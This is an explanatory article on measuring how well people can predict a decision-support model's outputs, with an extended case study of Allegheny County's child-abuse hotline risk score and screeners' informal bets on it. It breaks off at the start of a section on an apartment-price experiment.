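# Predicting an AI model's output: whether people can learn to do it, and what it gives those who oversee decision-support systems

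## What predicting a model's output means and how the skill is measured

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, label or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Judges use such software to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, lenders to evaluate loan applications, and doctors to diagnose patients. The person may follow the output, disregard it, or weigh it against facts missing from the software's data.

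Anyone who uses a decision-support system for long comes to expect particular outputs. A loan officer, for example, may feel sure that a file will get a poor score before seeing it. Researchers in human-computer interaction trace these expectations to the user's mental model, an internal picture of how the system behaves that the user relies on to predict and explain it. The picture need not match the system's inner workings. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose owner can set the dials sensibly without knowing how the cooling cycle works.

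Nobody can inspect a person's mental model directly. Researchers can ask people how well they understand a system, but people often rate their understanding higher than their test results support. Predictions have the advantage that they can be checked against the model's actual output. The person writes down what the model will return, and the researcher then runs the model and compares the two answers.

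Agreement between a person's predictions and a model's outputs is still only indirect evidence that the person understands the model. Popowski and colleagues showed some participants a social media feed that an algorithm had sorted purely by likes. Many of them explained the order by retweets, replies or views, yet could still predict it because these counts rise and fall together with likes. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a similar result with a simulated classifier of curves, where some participants predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern. They treat accurate prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding, and as the minimum that an explanation should make possible if it claims to help.

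### Four tasks in one phone call

In an invented case, a neighbour rings a child-abuse hotline because two small children cry alone in the flat next door most evenings. The family moved into the county last year. Software searches the county's records, finds one old report, and computes a risk score of 9 on a scale from 1 to 20, the same range that hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use.

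Forward simulation means predicting a model's output for a given input before seeing that output. For example, a worker might write down the score they expect the model to give a call before its score appears. Prediction accuracy is how closely a person's predictions match the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are right. If the model gives the call a 9, a worker who predicted 14 is off by five points, even if 14 would have been the better score.

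Counterfactual simulation means predicting how a model's output would change if the input changed in a stated way. The worker now knows that the call scored a 9, and has to predict what it would score if the county's records also held a report from last month. Being good at guessing original scores doesn't help, because the worker already has the original score and needs to know what would change it.

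Error prediction is judging in advance which cases a model will get wrong. The worker may know that the software has no access to other counties' records and therefore tends to give families who have just moved in scores that are too low. A recent move then marks an error boundary, the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong, described by features a person can see. This knowledge also helps with forward simulation, because it gives the worker a reason to expect a low score. But a worker could also predict a score of 9 from long habit without suspecting that it is wrong.

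The worker also has to decide whether the county should send someone tonight. The worker bases that decision on everything in the call, including the neighbour's tone and the children's ages. In this example, the worker's own rating of the risk is 13.

These tasks are easy to confuse because they often have the same answer. When the software's score and the worker's judgement are both sound, the same number serves as the forward simulation and as the worker's own rating. The tasks can be distinguished only in cases where the software errs or where it and the worker disagree. Running the software immediately shows whether a simulation was right, but error predictions and decisions have to be checked against what happened to the children, which the county may learn months later or never. This gives laboratory researchers a practical reason to prefer simulation.

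Error prediction is closer to the purpose of a decision-support system. Its designers want appropriate reliance, which means that people follow the output when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that trust in a model should take into account which examples it gets right, as well as how often it is right. Handing over control makes results no worse on average if the model errs only where people do too, but human supervision remains useful if it errs on cases that people would get right.

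Knowing how often a model is right is a weaker kind of knowledge than being able to predict its individual answers, because a person can know that a model answers about three in four questions correctly without knowing which ones it will miss. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) measured the weaker kind. Participants estimated how well another participant or an AI agent had performed on topics such as art, cities and maths, and earned a larger bonus the closer they came.

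### From hand calculation to prediction tests

Lipton wrote at a time when many papers called their models interpretable but few defined the word. One definition he offered was simulatability, which a model has if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A model meets this definition if it is small enough for a person to do the arithmetic. Lipton concluded that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since a person can't work through a linear model with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree any more than a neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the idea, capping the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them.

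The hotline worker does no such arithmetic and usually lacks the parameters for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) moved from calculating an output to anticipating it in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers judged interpretability on a "you'll know it when you see it" basis, and sorted the possible evaluations into three levels: experts doing their real job with the system, lay people doing a simplified task, and formal proxies with no people. Forward and counterfactual simulation belong to the second level. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must reproduce the model's output, "regardless of the true output". Such tests are cheap and need no domain experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem which features a simplified task must share with the real one for its results to apply there, and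 this problem affects every argument that prediction skill leads to better oversight.

Their counterfactual version, unlike the one now common, asked people what they would have to change in an input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead edited the input themselves and asked people for the new output, which is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the two kinds of simulation in the same way.

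Researchers also disagree on whether a person may decline to answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a study of explanations that language models write for their own answers, lets the human judge mark an altered question as one on which the explanation has no bearing. Its measure, simulation precision, counts only the rest:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{altered questions where the human's inference matches the model's answer}}{\text{altered questions on which the explanation implies an answer}}$$

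Hase and Bansal require participants to predict the model's output for every input, because a score that leaves out abstentions favours explanations that are accurate for a few cases and useless for the rest. This requirement is closer to the job of overseeing a system, where people have to deal with cases that no explanation covers.

### Scoring a set of predictions

The invented worker now handles six calls. Call E is the one about the crying children. All the figures are invented.

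| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 18 | 12 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Worker's prediction | 16 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| Worker's own risk rating | 14 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 5 |

Write $m_i$ for the model's output on case $i$, $p_i$ for the prediction and $n$ for the number of cases. Where outputs are labels, the simplest measure is the share of labels matched:

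$$\text{share matched} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } p_i = m_i}{n}$$

Baer and colleagues score their participants this way over 20 test curves, each of which the simulated classifier puts in class A or class B. The measure is too strict for a 20-point score, because a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by fifteen. The worker predicts the exact number once in six tries, on D. If predictions within two points also count as correct, the worker gets four of the six right.

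Mean absolute error uses the size of each miss:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - m_i|$$

The worker's misses are 2, 1, 3, 0, 5 and 1, which add up to 12 and average 2.0. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that earlier work had scored people's estimates of a linear model's output by absolute deviation, and that the field had no fixed protocol. The measure is in the same units as the score, so anyone who knows the scale can judge whether 2.0 is a large average miss. But it does not show where the misses lie, and here call E accounts for five of the twelve points.

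Many agencies attach a rule to a score, for instance that a supervisor must review every call at 14 or above. What the worker then needs to foresee is the side of the threshold $t$ on which the score will fall:

$$\text{threshold agreement} = \frac{\text{number of cases where } p_i \text{ and } m_i \text{ fall on the same side of } t}{n}$$

The worker correctly predicted whether the score would trigger a review in five of six calls. The exception was call E, where the worker expected a review but the score of 9 did not trigger one. Agreement does not account for how far a prediction is from the actual score. If the worker had predicted 13 for call C, eight points too high, agreement would have stayed at five of six, but the mean error would have risen to 2.8. Lowering the prediction for call E by one point, from 14 to 13, would have made agreement perfect.

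Rank correlation captures whether the worker can put cases in the model's order. Spearman's version takes the difference $d_i$ between a case's rank among the predictions and its rank among the model's scores. Without ties it is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. The hotline worker has only B and E the wrong way round, which gives 0.94. Popowski and colleagues use a related measure. They show people two posts, ask which one the algorithm will place higher, and calculate the share of pairs that people get right. By this measure, the hotline worker orders 14 of the 15 possible pairs correctly.

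Knowing the order of a model's scores is different from knowing their level. Suppose a second worker predicts every score exactly two points too high: 20, 14, 7, 17, 11 and 5. This worker also has a mean error of 2.0 and also lands on the right side of the threshold in five calls of six, but has a rank correlation of 1. Telling the second worker to subtract two points from every prediction would remove all the error, but no single correction would do the same for the first worker, whose errors differ from call to call.

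The last measure concerns how sure the person is. Suppose the worker attaches to each threshold prediction a probability $c_i$ of being right: 90% for A, 60% for B, 90% for C, 70% for D, 60% for E and 100% for F. Confidence is well calibrated if, of all predictions made at 70%, about 70% turn out right, and likewise at other levels. The crudest check subtracts the share of correct predictions from the average confidence. Here that is 78% minus 83%, so the worker is slightly underconfident. The Brier score is finer. With $h_i$ equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one,

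$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - h_i)^2$$

A perfect score is zero, and the worker gets 0.105. Someone who made the same predictions but gave 83% confidence every time would match the overall hit rate exactly but get 0.139, because they wouldn't show which prediction was doubtful. Confidence also helps in deciding whether to reopen a file, since an unexpectedly high score is a good reason to do so if the worker was almost certain it would be low, but is not very informative if the worker was guessing.

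### What the predictions have to beat

None of these figures means much by itself. A mean error of 2.0 could reflect close knowledge of the software, general knowledge of child welfare, or a model whose scores hardly vary. Telling these explanations apart requires scoring predictions made for the same cases without any knowledge of the model.

| | Worker's predictions | Worker's own ratings | Constant guess of 10 | Random guess (expected) |
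|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches out of 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Right side of 14, out of 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Rank correlation | 0.94 | 0.81 | undefined | 0 |

The lowest standard for judging someone's predictions is chance, which is 50% in the experiments of Baer and colleagues and of Popowski and colleagues because each question has two equally likely answers. On a short test, people can beat chance by luck. A person who tossed a coin for each of six threshold questions would get five or more right about one time in nine. With 20 questions, they would get 15 or more right about one time in fifty.

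A constant guess is often much harder to beat than chance. On the six scores, no constant guess does better than 10, which has an error of 4.7, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. On the threshold question, answering "no review" every time is right for four of the six calls. If a real tool flagged one call in twenty, that answer would be right 95% of the time, so a worker's 93% agreement would not show any skill. A constant guess doesn't rank the cases, so it has no rank correlation.

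The own-judgement baseline is the match with the model that a person would reach by giving their own answer to the task, with no knowledge of the model. It matters most when model and person are both competent, because two competent judges of the same calls will agree a good deal without knowing anything about each other. The worker's own ratings miss the scores by 3.0 on average. A simple ratio expresses the gain over any baseline:

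$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{\text{MAE of the predictions}}{\text{MAE of the baseline}}$$

The worker's predictions have 57% less error than the constant guess and 33% less than the worker's own ratings. Only the second reduction can count as knowledge of the software. On the threshold question, the predictions do no better than the worker's own ratings, which also fall on the right side in five of the six calls (they miss call D, where the worker's rating was 12 and the score was 15). Someone who saw only "five out of six" would wrongly take it as evidence that the worker understands the software.

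Even the 33% may come partly from knowing how widely the software's scores vary, not how it treats a particular kind of call. The software's scores run from 3 to 18, and the worker's ratings only from 5 to 14. A worker who had noticed only that the software uses more of the scale could move each rating 50% farther from the average, which would lower the error from 3.0 to about 2.7.

Call E shows projection, the most commonly suspected cause of wrong predictions. Projection is assuming that a model judges a case as you would. The worker rated the risk at 13 and expected the software to return 14. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) bases its account of explanation on projection, proposing that people first attribute their own beliefs about a case to the AI and then revise that guess in light of the explanations they receive.

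He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, put numbers on projection. In January 2025 they had 300 people in the United States make nine choices about money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The same people then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Write $\bar X$ for the average human choice, $X_i$ for one person's choice and $Y$ for the chatbot's. Their model of a person's prediction then comes to

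$$P_i = \bar X + r\,(Y - \bar X) + \rho\,(X_i - \bar X)$$

A person with correct beliefs has $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0$. If $r$ falls short of 1, people as a group place the chatbot too close to the average human, which He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection. If $\rho$ exceeds 0, each person also pulls the prediction towards their own choice, which they call self-projection. They estimate $r$ from the average prediction $\bar P$ by comparing two distances:

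$$\hat r = 1 - \frac{|\bar P - Y|}{|\bar P - Y| + |\bar P - \bar X|}$$

People gave 27 tokens on average, GPT-4o gave 49, and the average prediction was 32, so the formula gives 0.20, the highest of the nine values. The lowest was 0.08. The estimates of $\rho$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The formula ignores direction, which is a weakness. In a betting task, people staked 32 tokens and GPT-4o staked 12, while the average prediction was 36. The formula still gives 0.15, even though the average prediction was farther from GPT-4o's stake than people's own stake was.

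Participants made their own choices first, so they might have repeated the numbers they remembered when predicting the chatbot's choices. He and colleagues checked this with a tenth problem, which people predicted without answering it themselves. Those who had given more in the other giving tasks expected the chatbot to give more in the new one, so people seem to project a trait such as generosity and not just a remembered number. A second group of 300 predicted other people's choices and projected about as strongly, so the habit is not specific to predictions about machines.

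The hotline worker's figures are consistent with this. The worker's predictions match the model's scores better than the worker's own ratings do, but they are still closer to those ratings (an average difference of 1.7) than to the model's scores (2.0).

When the output is a label, people can predict it by working out the right answer themselves, but researchers can choose cases that make this less effective. If a model is right on 90% of cases, a person who knows every right answer but nothing about the model will predict its output correctly 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so that a person who always names the true label predicts the model's output correctly only 50% of the time.

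The remedy has a gap. Suppose a person answers correctly on a share $c$ of the cases that the model gets right and on a share $w$ of those it gets wrong. On a balanced test with two labels, giving one's own answer matches the model at the rate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w)$$

If $c$ and $w$ are equal, the match rate is 50% however good the person is. But people and models may well get the same hard cases wrong. With $c = 0.9$ and $w = 0.5$, the match rate rises to 70% even though the person still knows nothing about the model.

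Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found something similar using language models as stand-ins for human participants. The classifier under study had got half of the test cases wrong. Some stand-ins saw only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, yet on several datasets they matched more than 70% of its outputs, so they must have shared at least 40% of its errors. Explicitly telling a stand-in to simulate the classifier generally lowered the match. These results apply to people only by analogy, but they are a reason to measure each participant's own answers directly, even on a balanced test. A balanced test is also unlike any workplace, because the model is wrong half the time, so the resulting percentages cannot be used to predict how often a worker will be surprised on an ordinary day.

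### New cases and hidden answers

Test cases must be new to the person. A worker who saw the six calls and their scores yesterday could predict every score today from memory. Hase and Bansal pointed to three studies from 2018 and 2019 that had used the same items to explain a model and to test people on it. In their own forward test, people first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 other cases. They then returned to the 16 examples, now with explanations added, and predicted the same test cases again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations, but rereading the examples might help a little by itself, and the design has no group that rereads them without explanations.

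After each training question, Popowski et al. and Baer et al. tell people whether they were right. They give no feedback during the test, so that people don't keep learning while the researchers are trying to measure what they have learned.

An explanation can also reveal the answer. The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which shows which parts of an input contributed most to a model's output. Suppose the hotline software explained call D with a starting value of 8, plus 4 for earlier reports and plus 3 for the children's ages. A worker who saw this list before predicting would add the numbers and correctly answer 15, but would learn nothing that helps with the next call. The forward test, as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, has this flaw because it supplies the explanation together with the input. Hase and Bansal note that LIME, a widely used attribution method,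 displays a predicted probability that nearly reveals the model's output.

Explanations in plain words can also give away the output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) used a language model to estimate how often human-written explanations alone were enough to identify the answer, and found rates of about 85% and 97% in two collections of language tasks. The paper concludes that a correct prediction doesn't show that an explanation is good if the observer could have made the prediction from the input alone, or if the explanation just restates the output.

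Researchers have avoided this problem in several ways. Hase and Bansal withdraw explanations during the test in their forward version, and in their counterfactual version they explain the original input and ask about an edited one. Baer and colleagues keep the explanation on screen but design it so that participants cannot work out the answer from it alone. Their classifier labels a curve by whether a particular stretch contains a peak or a valley. The highlighting shows where that stretch is, but participants still have to look at the curve and know how to interpret it. Random bumps of similar size elsewhere in the curve keep people from finding the stretch without the highlighting, and prior knowledge doesn't help because the curves don't represent anything.

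Hiding the names of the labels is less reliable. Poché and colleagues replaced class names such as "surgeon" with codes so that their stand-ins could no longer answer from general knowledge. They then added a sham explanation that only linked the word "surgeon" to its code. It outscored every genuine explanation method they tried, and they recommend including such a sham whenever a test hides its labels.

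## Child-abuse hotline screeners who bet on the risk score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Its call screeners have worked with a computed risk score since August 2016, and some of them used to bet with each other, on their own initiative, on the score before it appeared. They were handling real calls and had years of practice and almost no instruction, so their case helps show what people learn about a model just by working with it. It reveals little about how well they learn it, because nobody recorded the bets.

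### The tool and the rules around it

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the software that produces the score, estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years of a report. According to an April 2024 paper by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs the hotline, the developers built the first version with nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and 800 features from administrative records. That version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped that prediction because a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

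The records cover everyone connected with a report and include earlier reports, criminal and juvenile justice, mental health and drug treatment. The first version of the tool used them to estimate a probability for each child, then sorted the probabilities into twenty equal-sized bands, from 1 for the lowest risk to 20 for the highest. The screen showed only the highest score of any child in the report (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*).

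Before the tool existed, screeners could consult the same records but had no fixed way of weighing them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) gives the example of a father's recent criminal record, which might decide one case and go unnoticed in the next. The law requires investigation of allegations of abuse or severe neglect, which made up 17% of reports in 2015, so staff have a choice only about reports of less severe neglect and similar concerns.

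A screener takes the call, looks up the people involved and fills in the report before running the tool. The screener has therefore already seen many of the records that the model uses, and can make an informed guess at the score. After running the tool, the screener recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means opening an investigation. A supervisor makes the decision and also sees the score, but investigators never do.

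The county made investigation the default for the highest scores. In the years researchers have studied most closely, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal made a report a "mandatory screen-in", which only a supervisor could override. By 2024 this rule covered scores of 18 to 20 if at least one child in the household was under 16, and a second rule set the default to no investigation for scores of 1 to 12 if all the children were at least seven. In these cases the screen shows "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of the number. Supervisors can still override either default.

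The county still uses the tool, which its public web page (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*) describes in the present tense. Critics still contest it. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the Justice Department was examining the tool after complaints about its effect on families with disabilities. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of child-protection agencies, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a disabled couple's lawsuit over the removal of their child. The suit names only people as defendants, but the group expects the algorithm to come under scrutiny too. Rittenhouse (2026), however, found that the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in screening decisions and in removals from home.

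### Bets before the score and reruns after it

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline over two visits. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched all but two of them work. They saw screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also saw two supervisors make 14 decisions. Much of what they report about the workers' habits therefore comes from the workers' own accounts.

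Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked, although many had used it for years. One screener asked the interviewer which features the tool used. The training that workers remembered covered how to run the tool and view the score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) mentions a three-hour session before the launch on what risk modelling is, how the developers built the model and how well it predicted. In 2024 the county still listed a training module for new staff among its plans. A later training experiment in the same setting gave novices practice with a risk score.

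The county kept the details from its staff on purpose. The tool's designers and administrators worried that screeners who knew what affected the score would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

The screeners taught themselves to predict the risk score. One recalled how colleagues would "gamble on what this score's gonna be". Another said that a screener would usually research the family, see a long history and other troubles, and name a number before running the tool. This is forward simulation with immediate feedback. They did it as a group, although the official procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to a report. They sat close together in an open office, heard each other's calls and talked over scores that puzzled them.

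Kawakami and colleagues write that such experience let workers make predictions that were "often accurate". But the researchers had no record of guesses to compare with the scores, so they could not calculate the average error or the share of correct guesses. The workers were also recalling past games, and people may remember their correct guesses better than their wrong ones.

Figures from Cheng and Chouldechova allow a rough estimate of what the guesses would have had to beat. From December 2016 to December 2019, the displayed scores averaged about 13, with a standard deviation of just under 5. The average distance from the mean can't exceed the standard deviation, so someone who guessed 13 for every call would have missed by less than five points on average. Up to July 2018, about one report in ten carried the mandatory label, so someone who always bet against the label would have been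 right about nine times out of ten.

Screeners who bet on the tool's scores by assuming they would match their own judgement would probably have done badly. Before the tool's launch, according to the county's 2024 paper, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and turned away a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The comparison is rough, because a decision to investigate depends on more than risk, but it suggests that if the bets were good, the screeners had learned something about the tool.

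Workers also tested how a relative's records affected the score by running the tool without that person, then adding the person back and running it again. Comparing the two scores showed how much including the relative changed the result, so the worker didn't have to predict it. The comparison didn't isolate the effect of a single feature, though, because a relative adds both a personal history and one more person to the count. One screener described a mother with no record at the agency whose case became an automatic screen-in once the report included the father, who had children with other people well known to the agency.

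Some workers wanted the software to make it easy to remove a fact and see the resulting score. This fits the findings of *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a companion study that showed workers ten possible redesigns. The workers liked the ones that offered more understanding, control and feedback, but some standard statistical ideas, such as comparing a family with similar past cases, made them uncomfortable.

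Reruns are informative only if an unchanged report gets the same score each time. One supervisor ran the same report several times and saw the score change seemingly at random, even from 14 to 7, though the inputs appeared unchanged. Kawakami and colleagues do not identify the cause. Something may have changed without the supervisor seeing it, since De-Arteaga and colleagues note that adults' roles in a case, and the information about them, can change as the case develops. Whatever the cause, such jumps limit how accurate any prediction can be. A guess of 14 would have been right on one run and seven points too high on another. Some workers concluded that the tool was unreliable, and one compared using it to religious faith.

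### What workers believed and what the model weighed

Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' beliefs with the weights in the county's published documentation. A positive weight means the feature raises the estimated risk when all other features stay the same. The county has revised the model more than once, so the documented weights may differ somewhat from those that produced the scores workers remembered.

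| What workers believed | What the documentation showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat referrals raise the score | Past referrals had a positive weight | Right |
| Contact with public services raises it | Substance-abuse records had a small positive weight, but records of neurotic disorders had a small negative one | Partly right |
| Public welfare records count | The model stopped using them in November 2018 | Outdated |
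| More people on a report raise the score | The numbers of parents, alleged perpetrators and victims had positive weights | Right |
| This holds for every kind of person | The number of children had a negative weight | Reversed |
| The type of allegation has little effect (some workers) | The model had used broad categories of allegation since 2018 | Outdated |
| Younger victims get higher scores | Infants, toddlers and preschool children had more weight than teenagers | Right |

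Both outdated beliefs concern changes the county made in 2018. It added the allegation categories because workers wanted the score to reflect what callers reported, but some workers did not know about the change. During one observation, a screener said that allegations had no effect. The screener then reran the tool on an old truancy case with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse, and the score went up.

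The reversed belief about the number of children may have hurt the screeners' guesses less than it seems. The negative weight means that an additional child lowers the score if everything else stays the same, which it seldom does. A larger family often brings more parents, more alleged victims and more history, all of which raise the score. Because the screen shows the highest score of any child, each additional child also adds another chance of a high score. A screener who expected large families to score high could therefore be right for the wrong reason, as some people were about the feed sorted by likes.

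To predict a score, workers need to know the size of each effect as well as its direction, such as whether five past referrals add one point or six. Kawakami and colleagues could not tell how accurate the workers' beliefs about these sizes were. Some effects were large. Youth Today reported that researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union had found that the use of county behavioural-health services could add up to three points. The workers knew that their rules were crude. One had seen families with long histories get low scores, and another said that screeners constantly assumed that one particular factor had to be driving a score.

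Workers used these beliefs to decide when to distrust the score. Screeners expected a family in a custody dispute to get a high score whether or not the child was in danger, because the parents may report each other repeatedly. A supervisor gave the example of teenagers who were reported only for missing school but got a high score because of their family history. In both examples, workers had drawn an error boundary by combining a belief about what drives the score with knowledge the model lacked. Sometimes that knowledge was about a single family. In one case, a father's records seemed to have raised the score, but a screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the staff overrode the recommendation.

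Whether the score was wrong in such cases depends on what it was supposed to predict. The workers wanted to know if a child was safe now, but the tool estimates the risk of removal within two years. A truant teenager could be safe at home tonight but still quite likely to enter foster care. The workers' error boundaries may therefore partly mark the cases where a child's immediate danger differs from the risk of later removal.

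The screeners generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14, which they found hard to interpret. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found the same pattern in transcripts of discussions among caseworkers, who attended to very high and very low scores and passed over the rest. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and took too little account of context, and they seldom changed their decision to fit the score. For people who work this way, predicting whether a score will be 11 or 13 has little practical value, but predicting a 19 may matter a good deal.

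### Manipulated inputs and counted overrides

The county worries about manipulation because a screener who can predict how an entry will change the score can choose the entry that produces the score they want. Screeners have limited opportunities to do this, because the tool takes most of its data from records they can't alter, and leaving people out of a final report would make it inaccurate. The allegation category is one of the few inputs that depend on a screener's own interpretation. One participant, who believed that allegations affected the score, avoided going "super crazy" with them when that might raise it unfairly.

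This happened even though the county kept the details from its staff. Kawakami and colleagues doubt, with good reason, that the secrecy achieved its purpose. Workers could tilt a score if they knew which way an entry pushed it, and they had learned that for several features. The county had also published its methodology online, including a list of the variables in the first model. The secrecy also left workers distrustful of the tool and feeling ill-equipped to use it well.

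Even a worker who correctly suspected an error was under pressure to go along with the score. Workers had to justify each override in writing, and an analytics team discussed at monthly meetings how often staff had overridden mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew of an official limit, but workers felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one. Some said they had followed the score against their better judgement to avoid complaints that they weren't using the tool. Several had stopped sending feedback because they got either no reply or an explanation of why the score was right.

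Concern about caseworkers' workload had the opposite effect. One screener thought that following every recommendation would force the county to hire at least 50% more caseworkers. The researchers watched a supervisor turn away a case with a score of 13, partly to spare caseworkers the extra work.

Screeners' accounts of how much they relied on the score were not always correct. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same person switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was below the mandatory threshold, so the screener was free to decide either way.

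### Wrong scores that screeners did not know were wrong

For part of its history, the tool displayed faulty scores. Some database queries returned zero when they should have returned a count or a yes, so the model left out parts of a family's history. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still look up the correct records in the databases. The county's 2024 paper dates the fault to the tool's first year, but Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019, two and a half years after the launch.

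The fault created a natural experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from the correct data, using 11,802 referrals on which staff had a choice. Most displayed scores were correct or close. Staff screened in 66% of the referrals displayed with the mandatory label. They were somewhat less likely to follow the label when the correct score did not justify it, but they still screened in 57% of those referrals.

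The screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Cases that should have carried the mandatory label were investigated about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions support the screeners' judgement. In the same 11-to-15 band, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen the score, although they may have relied on the same records as the screeners.

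Cheng and Chouldechova found a similar pattern after adjusting for the displayed score, the allegations and other features of the case. Compared with cases whose score was correct, cases with an underestimated score were 12 percentage points more likely to be investigated, and those with an overestimated score were only about 4 points less likely. They suggest that overestimates may be harder to recognise, and that staff may worry more about missing a child at risk than about making a needless visit.

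De-Arteaga and colleagues argue from these results that people should stay in charge of such decisions. The results do not show that anyone noticed an unexpected score. Suppose the records list six earlier reports, but the screen shows a 9 because the model counted none of them. One screener expected a 17, is surprised, and goes back to the records. Another had no expectation about the score but has read the file and disagrees with the 9. A third never looks at the score. All three recommend an investigation, so the county's data record the same decision for each of them.

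Some screeners must have differed from the third one, because decisions moved towards the score after the launch. Staff screened in 71% of the cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, up from 58% before the launch. Still, the rate of investigation among underestimated cases held steady, as one would expect if people decided mainly from the file. Measuring how much the score itself changed decisions requires a comparison with staff who don't see it, as in a field trial at another child-protection agency. The pressure against overrides creates the opposite problem, because a screener who noticed a strange score may have followed it anyway. The override rate could therefore overstate or understate how often people noticed.

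Surprise may not have played a large part, because screeners learned what to expect from scores that the fault had already distorted. A screener who often saw low scores for families with long histories would come to expect them and see nothing odd in the next one. Screeners could even get better at predicting the displayed score by getting used to the fault.

To see whether experience helped, Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch, with 16 junior screeners hired after it and 49 temporary ones. Each additional point of displayed score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in a senior screener's chance of screening a case in, and 1.1 in a junior's. Over the whole scale, that is about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors, so the newer workers' decisions followed the score a little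 more closely. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable data on what later happened to the children, and do not claim that either group decided better.

Senior screeners, juniors and temporary staff did not clearly differ in how they responded to faulty scores. Outside the mandatory cases, an underestimated score was associated with an increase in investigations of about 14 points for senior screeners, 15 for juniors and 14 for temporary staff. The senior screeners differed from the others in having judged cases without a score, so the comparison concerns the effect of that experience. It doesn't show whether people who were good at predicting the score caught more of its errors, because nobody had measured how well each person could predict it.

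To find that out, the county would need to record each screener's guess before the score appears, along with the screener's own rating of the case. It has collected similar ratings before. Its 2024 paper describes an earlier study in which screeners rated cases from 1 to 3 for risk and for the threat to the child's safety, and their decisions followed these ratings more closely than they followed the tool's score. The bets would have supplied the guesses, but screeners only spoke them aloud across the office.

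## Guessing an apartment-price model with its workings shown or hidden

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a series of online experiments that, unlike the hotline, recorded both what people guessed and what they decided. They asked people to guess what price a model would give an apartment, showed them the model's price, then asked what they thought the apartment had really sold for. Some participants could see how the model worked and others could not. The final version of the paper (2021) covers four experiments with 3,800 participants.

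People predicted the model's output best when the model was simple and they could see its workings. But they did not follow the model more closely when doing so would have helped them, and in three of the four experiments, people who saw the workings were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

### The price formula

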